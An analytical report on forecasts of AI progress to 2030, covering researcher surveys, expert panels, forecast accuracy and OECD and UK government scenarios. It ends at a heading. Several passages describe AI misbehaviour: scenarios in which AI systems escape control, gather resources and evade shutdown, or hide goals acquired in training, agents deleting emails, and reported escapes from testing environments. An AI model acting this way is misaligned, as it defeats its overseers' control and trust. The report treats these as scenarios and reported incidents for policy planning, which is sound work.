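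Price also limits use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argued that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they think the best models will matter most. They expect AI's impact to become even more uneven. On that view, many employers in 2030 will be using cheap models well behind the frontier, though they would not be behind for long, because the cost of any given ability falls steeply.

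There may soon be more AI labour than firms know how to use. In October, Epoch AI calculated that the computing power now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

### Very capable AI with modest economic effects

The share of working time that AI saves is the product of three numbers: the share of work that AI can do well, the share of that work for which firms actually use it, and the time it saves there after checking. The following figures are invented to show how they combine:

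| Case | Work AI can do well | Firms use it for | Time saved | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI, slow adoption | 60% | 15% of that | 40% | 3.6% |
| Less capable AI, fast adoption | 30% | 70% of that | 40% | 8.4% |
| Very capable AI, fast adoption | 60% | 70% of that | 40% | 16.8% |

In the first case, AI can do most of the economy's work but saves less than half as much labour as in the second. Over four years, 3.6% is about 0.9% a year. American productivity normally grows by 1.5% to 2% a year, so economists would notice the difference, but most people would not feel they were living through a transformation.

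The three numbers are not independent. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task completely once AI meets the human standard for it, as Epoch has begun to do with charts. The time saved on that task then jumps towards 100%, which gives firms a much stronger reason to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that no threshold of capability would lead to sudden impacts. Epoch's experience suggests this is wrong for a single task, but it may still be true for the economy as a whole. Thousands of tasks would cross their thresholds at different times, so the total impact would rise smoothly, much as Li and colleagues found for AI's performance. The main exception would be an AI that could learn on the job, since it could cross many of those thresholds at about the same time.

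Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would also do little to delay AI research. A few thousand people at the leading companies do most of this research, and they use every new model immediately. If AI doubled or tripled the pace of their work, the direct effect on GDP would be too small to measure. Weak productivity figures in 2030 would therefore not mean that frontier AI had stopped improving.

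## What experts and forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

Extrapolating trends in compute, test scores and task length produces very different forecasts for 2030, so planners also rely on people's judgement. Published AI researchers, expert panels, users of prediction websites and the heads of AI companies disagree by decades about when AI will match people at all cognitive work. Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

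### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It tries to avoid hearing only from people with strong views by writing to every author whose address it can find, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paying those who reply, according to its *FAQ*. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The project invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

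The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will be as likely as not. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Portfolio:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
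| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The researchers' expected wait fell by 27 years over eight years, and their date has moved earlier three times in a row. Forecasters who took full account of what they knew would be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier, because if they expected to choose an earlier date next year, they would choose it now. The researchers have therefore probably been slow to react to progress, though different people answered each time.

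The sample may also bias the results towards later dates. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less than they used to. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI sooner than other respondents. Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

Question wording affects the forecasts more than either of these biases does. In 2023 the median date was 2047 when the question covered every task (HLMI) but 2116 when it covered every occupation (full automation of labour). In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, and the researchers could not fully explain the gap.

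Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents name the year by which they think HLMI will have a certain chance of arriving, such as 50%, while others estimate the chance that it will arrive within a certain number of years. Sarma and colleagues note that such differences can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To combine the answers, an analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then merges the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. As a simple example of the second step, suppose three researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, 2045 and 2150 respectively. Their median date is 2045, but their mean date is 2076.

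For planning around 2030, the probabilities forecasters give for earlier years are more useful than the year by which they reach 50%. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 16% by 2030.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Panel members answer new questions every month and sometimes answer old ones again, so the institute can see whether they change their minds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff at policy think tanks. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events,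 and of about 1,000 members of the public.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast whether and when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

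The institute summarises this as a median forecast of 2050, which leaves out the "if". Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and probably don't reach 50% until the late 2050s. They also imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2030 must be lower. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of separate answers doesn't give an exact result.

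The experts' nearer-term forecasts are hard to reconcile with the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. They expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and eight-hour tasks by 2030. That is one and a quarter doublings at nearly three years each, compared with a doubling time of seven months in METR's long-run trend. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks in 2028, and the public expected them in 2037.

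*Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the panel's first results, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. One reader objected that the announcement misreported the answers. The scenario is awkward in any case, because it combines achievements that could arrive years apart.

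### Prediction websites and company leaders

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's dates react to news faster than an annual survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's expected wait for AGI had shrunk from 50 years to five by 2025. The wait then grew, and ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) put the date for the harder of the site's two AGI questions at about November 2033.

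Company leaders generally expect AGI much sooner. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and ABC Money listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting it in 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, now expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, by which he means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

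| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | Even odds by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as most panellists judge it | Roughly 20% by 2039 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by fixed tests | Even odds by November 2033 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
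| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | About 65% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. An AI could design its successor, or match an ordinary person, long before it outperformed leading professionals in every office occupation at an affordable price. But the different milestones are unlikely to explain the whole gap between a 65% chance within about a year and a 20% chance within 13 years.

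Company leaders see new models months before anyone else, which should make their short-range forecasts better. They also raise money from investors who hope AGI is near.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Few people five years ago predicted today's AI, according to the 2026 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, described in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). More recent forecasts have also mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

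| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: even odds of 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
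| Share of work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues gives the experts' FrontierMath forecast, as well as their forecast for 2027, which was an even chance of AI reaching 55%. By September 2026, AI had passed both 55% and the higher level of 75%, the latter more than three years early. But the comparison is not quite fair to the experts, because Epoch AI changed the test after finding errors in about a third of the problems. If all of those errors made the official answer wrong, no model could have scored much above 67% on the original test, so 75% was out of reach. On the same assumption, AI's score of 40% at the end of 2025 was already about 60% of the maximum. The experts underestimated the speed of progress, but by less than the published scores suggest.

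Todd forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and claims to have been more bullish than most. That is clearly true for 2030 but hard to confirm for 2026, because the experts' forecast of 55% for 2027 implies a fairly high score a year earlier.

On task length, Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The forecasters look slightly better in the panel's own figures. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast of 3 hours but below the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. The result was still embarrassing for the forecasters, because the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and doubled before the survey closed on 11 May.

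Todd's ranking of the groups may also be out of date. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected both AGI and eight-hour tasks slightly sooner than experts did. Panellists also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points, about twice as much as experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament also gives little reason to prefer either group. In 2022, 169 people answered its questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

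Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about benchmark scores as percentages instead of odds, and so underestimated how quickly low scores would rise.

### The surprise in mathematics

The largest error concerned mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven about 28 years earlier than that, on 8 September 2026. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it, using computing worth many millions of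 dollars, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

Todd correctly describes this as a survey of more than 1,000 researchers, but AI Impacts puts most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. If it did so here, between 79 and 790 people answered this question. A smaller random sample makes the median less precise without biasing it, and could not plausibly explain an error of 28 years.

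The year 2054 is also 12 years later than the same survey's date for HLMI, so the researchers seem to have expected AI to match people at everything else before it solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. In fact, AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis while it was still failing most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Forecasts made only a year before the event were also too cautious. In the late summer of 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Their question is easier to satisfy than the survey's because it counts a solution by a mathematician working with AI. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few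 who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

AI's progress in mathematics was broad and not limited to one spectacular proof. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), an August review, found 717 mentions of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 partly resolved. These figures probably exaggerate AI's success rate, since mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts. A list of problems that someone else chose in advance is a better test. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by the autumn AI had solved 10 of the 49 open problems in a FrontierMath collection, five alone and five with human help. One of the ten ranked as a breakthrough and another as a major advance. This 20% success rate is remarkable for problems that nobody had solved, though it is far below the 94% on FrontierMath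 problems with known answers.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. By September 2026, the website had settled five of the 11 well-known public predictions it tracks. Four had failed because their dates were too early. The only success was forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

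Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. It did not, but in June 2026 Anthropic's leadership estimated that AI was writing more than 90% of the company's own code, so the prediction came true there about half a year late. Google's share had reached only 75% in April, and the share across all programmers is probably lower. These results fit Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

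Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 also looks early rather than wrong, given how much work agents now do at AI companies. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was less accurate. A year later, AI still falls short of ordinary employees at many office tasks.

The oldest failed prediction in the Ledger is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 the AI pioneer said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Instead, the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. The Ledger graded Hinton on employment, but his prediction was about ability. An AI could read scans better than radiologists and still not replace them, since hospitals also need someone to talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the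 diagnosis. The employment figures show that Hinton's career advice was bad, but they don't measure how well AI could read scans in 2021.

### Small effects on jobs and output

Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. In April, Chivers (2026) noted in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that many economists blamed high interest rates, not AI, for rising unemployment among graduates.

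The forecasters deserve only modest credit for this. National output rarely changes course within 18 months, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast. They also slightly underestimated adoption, forecasting 4% of work when the true figure was 5.7%. Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030. If the two measures are the same, use would have to grow by only 26% a year from the end of 2025 to reach that level.

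Forecasts of modest growth in 2030 have not yet been tested. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to estimate growth under three scenarios for AI progress. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's summary, these groups expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in the middle scenario. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. Accurate forecasts for 2026, when few firms had reorganised around AI, are weak evidence that the 2030 forecasts will also be accurate.

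### What 18 months of results can establish

Sarma and colleagues found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration, meaning whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each, when the true chance is 20%. There is still a 38% chance that no more than one of them happens, and the forecaster would then look well calibrated despite giving half the true probability. Todd could grade only five formal forecasts. Three results fell inside the expected range, and two were much higher.

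The five results are also correlated. If forecasters chose good medians on five unrelated questions, AI would beat all five about 3% of the time (one half to the fifth power). But AI that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, and earns its developer more money. If one underlying trend drove all five results, AI could beat all five medians up to half the time. Todd's comparison is good evidence that progress in 2025 and 2026 was faster than people expected, but it counts as one or two surprises rather than five.

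The errors visible so far also depend on how far ahead a forecast looks. A forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2054 proves too slow if the milestone comes earlier, but it can't be proved too fast until 2054 has passed. After 18 months, long-range forecasts can therefore only have been shown to underestimate progress. Bold short-range predictions like Musk's tend to overestimate it, since few of them can turn out too cautious. This helps explain how Todd and the Ledger could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. They also selected different forecasts, with Todd drawing mostly on numerical forecasts of test scores and revenue, and the Ledger mostly on what it calls "the loudest public predictions".

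Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress may now overcorrect. Lifland and colleagues warned that the modelling behind their new 2027 dates might contain errors because they wanted to publish quickly after METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones observed that the people most worried about an AI takeover used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now talk about the next few years. These people belong to a small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Mowshowitz, who also moved towards earlier dates, worried that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

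Forecasters can easily overcorrect by counting the same evidence several times. A planner might think there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path, with a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030, and a 70% chance that it is on a slow path, with a 10% chance of reaching it. The planner's overall forecast is then 25%. A new result that is three times as likely on the fast path raises the chance of that path to 56% and the forecast to 38%. If the planner treats four closely related results of this kind as independent evidence, the chance of the fast path rises to 97% and the forecast to 59%.

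The new results bear on some forecasts more than others. Surveyed researchers were 28 years out on mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof, but that error doesn't justify moving the forecast date for automating a hospital ward 28 years earlier. Most forecasters were much closer on how much work AI would assist by the end of 2025.

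## The 2030 scenarios written for governments

Governments have to plan for 2030 while forecasters still disagree by decades, so several official bodies have written scenarios. In February, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) set out four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The UK's Government Office for Science published five in June, replacing a set it had written in 2023.

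### How the UK office builds its scenarios

The method comes from the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the office prepared quickly to inform the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office began with 27 important and uncertain factors, such as how autonomous AI would be and how far countries would rely on global supply chains. It grouped these under five headings: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its use, and global cooperation.

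For each heading they described two extreme outcomes. For capability, the low extreme is AI that only responds to prompts under human oversight, and the high extreme is an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Two outcomes under each of five headings give 32 combinations. The staff then compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that contained incompatible outcomes. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes 8 of the 32, so a few such judgements are enough to reduce the list to 13. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each. Because the vote favoured variety, a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that it is likely.

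For the 2026 edition the office kept this framework but rewrote every narrative. It separated job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each one. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios cover only a small sample of the possibilities. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to start like one and turn into another.

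### The OECD's four scenarios

In their scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues mainly varied the pace of AI progress after 2025. They reviewed research, interviewed nine specialists and extended existing trends, using evidence up to October 2025. They described AI's abilities with nine OECD indicators, from language to robotics, on which 5 means roughly human level. The best AI of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each.

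In "Progress Stalls", the AI of 2030 is much like that of 2025. It can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but users have to give it detailed instructions and check its answers for invented facts. It hardly learns anything after its release. This could happen if larger models and more training in reasoning stopped helping, if investment collapsed, or if nobody found another idea as important as the Transformer. The historical analogy is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply above that speed.

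In the "Progress Slows" scenario, AI still improves, but the easy gains have run out, and shortages of money, energy or data limit larger training runs. By 2030 it handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and reasons at a researcher's level in structured fields such as mathematics. It is a useful assistant, but people still define its tasks and review important decisions. Hobbs and colleagues compare the slowdown to antibiotic discovery. Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, but far fewer once existing methods had found the easy ones.

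"Progress Continues" assumes that AI improves as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did in the previous five years, through existing or new methods. Its analogy is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. By 2030 in this scenario, AI can complete month-long, entirely digital professional projects with only general direction from people. It can also learn on the job to some extent, using stored notes and frequent retraining.

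In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. It pursues broad goals and revises them when circumstances change. It scores 5 on seven indicators but 4 on the two physical ones, because most robots still lag behind people. Growing compute, new breakthroughs and AI's contribution to AI research drive this progress. The precedent is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

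Technologies have followed all four patterns, but the analogies are weak evidence about which one AI will follow. Aircraft ran into a known physical limit. The nearest equivalent for AI in the OECD paper is the supply of electric power, which Hobbs and colleagues do not expect to start slowing the growth of training runs until around 2030.

They also projected the length of software tasks that AI would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. The projected length is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and over a month if it accelerates. The OECD paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. Its 24 days are therefore about 580 hours, or more than three months of full-time work, and its 2 days are six working days.

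### The UK's five scenarios

The UK office groups its scenarios into three trajectories for AI's abilities. The two slower trajectories each have two narratives, which describe AI with similar abilities but differ in who controls it and how society responds.

On the slowest trajectory, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and beats experts at programming and cybersecurity, while skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. In "Slow Burn", organisations give AI little autonomy, the economy barely benefits, and job losses fall mostly on junior staff in a few sectors. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones. Businesses can adopt AI cheaply, but so can criminals and hostile states. Some AI systems also escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

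On the middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. Two of the five scenarios combine these abilities with very different economies, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict its economic effects. In "Augmented Growth", the most hopeful of the five, people still check most of AI's work, partly because there is too little compute to automate everything. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In "Transformation Economy", firms start replacing remote workers in large numbers in 2029, and only half of those workers find new jobs. UK economic growth falls because consumers have less to spend and most of the profits go abroad.

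"Take-Off" is the only scenario on the fastest trajectory. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The American government and the leading companies jointly control the best systems, and the public gets models that are about six months behind the best ones. During training, the leading system acquired goals that it conceals while officials put it in charge of critical infrastructure. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, but unemployment is higher than in a recession.

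The office scored the scenarios as follows, with 5 for the most capable AI, the widest access, the best security, and so on:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
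| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In every scenario where capability is 3 or higher, adoption is 4 or 5. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could spread slowly, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it wrote no scenario in which this happens. It also wrote none in which AI both surpasses experts and does what its operators intend. A department that tested a policy against all five scenarios would miss both possibilities.

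### The two sets side by side

| Pace of progress | OECD: what AI can do in 2030 | UK: what AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Tasks that take people hours, with detailed instructions and checking | No scenario |
| Slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | Tasks of several days in fields such as programming, but not open-ended work (Slow Burn, Open Frontier) |
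| Continues | Month-long digital projects under general direction | Most of a remote worker's tasks, including projects of a month or more (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy) |
| Accelerates | Most or all cognitive work at human level or above | Virtually all cognitive work better than experts (Take-Off) |

The UK and OECD scenarios differ most at the low end. Even the lowest capability score in the UK set means AI that is substantially better than the systems of June 2026, so the UK has no equivalent of the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. The UK also sets a higher standard at the top, where its AI has to outperform experts and the OECD's may only match people.

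Scenarios from other institutions differ more in their assumptions about the economy than about the technology. The World Economic Forum combined two speeds of AI progress with two levels of workforce readiness into four scenarios for jobs in 2030. Kommersant's *ИИ заступает на смену* reported that job displacement is limited in only one of them. The International Monetary Fund has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others on two scenarios, one in which adoption is gradual and uneven and one in which it is fast and widespread, according to NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*.

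*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a mathematical model of the economy instead of a narrative. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. "Take-Off" describes more capable AI than the extreme scenario does, but much slower economic growth.

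### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Neither Hobbs and colleagues nor the UK office says how likely their scenarios are. The office distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from deep uncertainty, which more data and calculation cannot resolve. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) explain that many dangers from AI are deeply uncertain because there is little history to learn from, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use.

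There are practical reasons, too, for not giving the scenarios probabilities. A narrative with dozens of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so the probability that all of it comes true is close to zero and useless to a planner. The UK scenarios also assume that ministers do nothing new, and any probability would depend on that assumption.

These reasons apply less to the three capability trajectories, which are simple enough to forecast. The LEAP panel's experts did put probabilities on rapid and slow progress by 2030. Without such figures, a reader may assume that the four plausible scenarios are equally likely. But the specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected abilities in 2030 that matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", though they all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions.

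### The evidence that all four are plausible

One argument for a stall or slowdown is that users did not prefer GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, to a version of GPT-4o that was probably much smaller. Another is that training in reasoning might not help outside fields such as mathematics and programming. But GPT-4.5 did better than earlier models on many benchmarks. Training methods also became steadily more efficient after 2012, and Hobbs and colleagues thought researchers would likely find at least some further improvements by 2030.

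As evidence for acceleration, Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI has already produced better algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training. Trials with programmers gave conflicting results. At a group of companies including Microsoft and Accenture, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks, but METR's early 2025 trial found that experienced developers were slower when they used AI. Shortages of compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could also cancel out much of AI's help.

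In the *International AI Safety Report*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reached the same range from similar evidence, such as room for more compute but a shortage of high-quality text. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people worked on more than one of these reports. The safety report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper, and Bengio was one of the nine people interviewed for it. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios.

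The evidence has also shifted toward acceleration since October 2025. METR's trial, the main experimental evidence against acceleration, used models that are now long out of date, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A slowdown before 2030 is still plausible, but it would now have to reverse an acceleration.

### Slow scenarios that events have overtaken

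The OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. It assumed that AI in 2030 could complete software tasks that take people about four hours. In February 2026, the month the scenario was published, METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the difference comes from METR's new set of tasks, which raised its result for GPT-5 by 55%, but correcting for that raises the OECD's figure to only about seven hours. AI could still stop improving, but a planner who wants to test a stall should start from the models of December 2026.

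"Progress Slows" is partly out of date as well. AI has surpassed the level of a researcher in mathematics, at least on some famous problems. If time horizons double every seven months from 12 hours, they will pass the scenario's 48 hours in about April 2027, three years ahead of the scenario.

The UK office's minimum for 2030 is AI that supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. AI has already passed that limit in mathematics, where it has solved several open problems without human help and generated OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians still guide much of this work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the limit remains a fair description of AI in most other sciences.

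The timing in "Slow Burn" is a bigger problem. Progress in the scenario slows only after 2028, but AI in 2026 can already do much of what the scenario describes for 2030. For example, AI writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, and agents finish software tasks that take people a day or more. Two more years of progress, even at half the recent pace, would probably take AI past the scenario's description of programming and mathematics. Progress in those fields would have to slow almost immediately to match "Slow Burn" in 2030.

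Other parts of the slow scenarios have been largely accurate. AI still struggles with open-ended work, as Epoch AI found when it tried models on its own staff's tasks, and agents still cannot build up skill over months in a job. The scenario in either set that best matches today's AI may be "Forgetful AI", one of eight variants that Hobbs and colleagues describe alongside their main scenarios. In it, AI can carry out long tasks and produce useful creative work, but tends to fail when it has to retain something that was not in its training data. They class this variant as a form of continued progress, which suggests that AI can advance far in one of the faster scenarios and still have the weakness that most limits its use in offices.

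Security incidents in 2026 also fit neither of the UK's slow scenarios. In "Slow Burn", agents surprise their operators by deleting emails, but the consequences are limited. In "Open Frontier", AI systems escape control, but the models are widely available and hard to monitor. Régis and colleagues report that agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have recently escaped their testing environments. Those companies develop some of the most closely guarded models in the world, so such escapes can happen without wide access to AI.

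### Whether the fastest scenarios are fast enough

Hobbs and colleagues modelled acceleration by assuming that the first doubling of task length takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They call the 10% relatively arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 30% less time, even infinitely many doublings would take under two years in total (7 + 4.9 + 3.4 months and so on), and the scenario would arrive in 2027. If each took 3% less time, it would arrive in 2034.

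So far AI has moved faster than their fastest curve. After the same correction for METR's new tasks, that curve gives about seven hours for February 2026, while METR measured 12. METR's range of 5 to 66 hours is too wide for this to prove much by itself, but most of it is above the curve.

The UK's "Take-Off" scenario begins in 2029. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028. That is nearly the same milestone, at least a year earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had described such a future before either official set of scenarios appeared.

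Many experts, including many on the LEAP panel, consider these dates far too early. But the fastest scenario in a set meant for testing policies only has to be credible, and by that standard neither set is fast enough. If AI surpassed experts in 2027, governments would face at least three more years of progress before the end of 2030. The only official text that describes such progress beyond human level is the OECD's "Superintelligence" variant, a single paragraph that Hobbs and colleagues label speculative. The UK office could close most of the gap by setting "Take-Off" two years earlier.

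### How official expectations moved between 2023 and 2026

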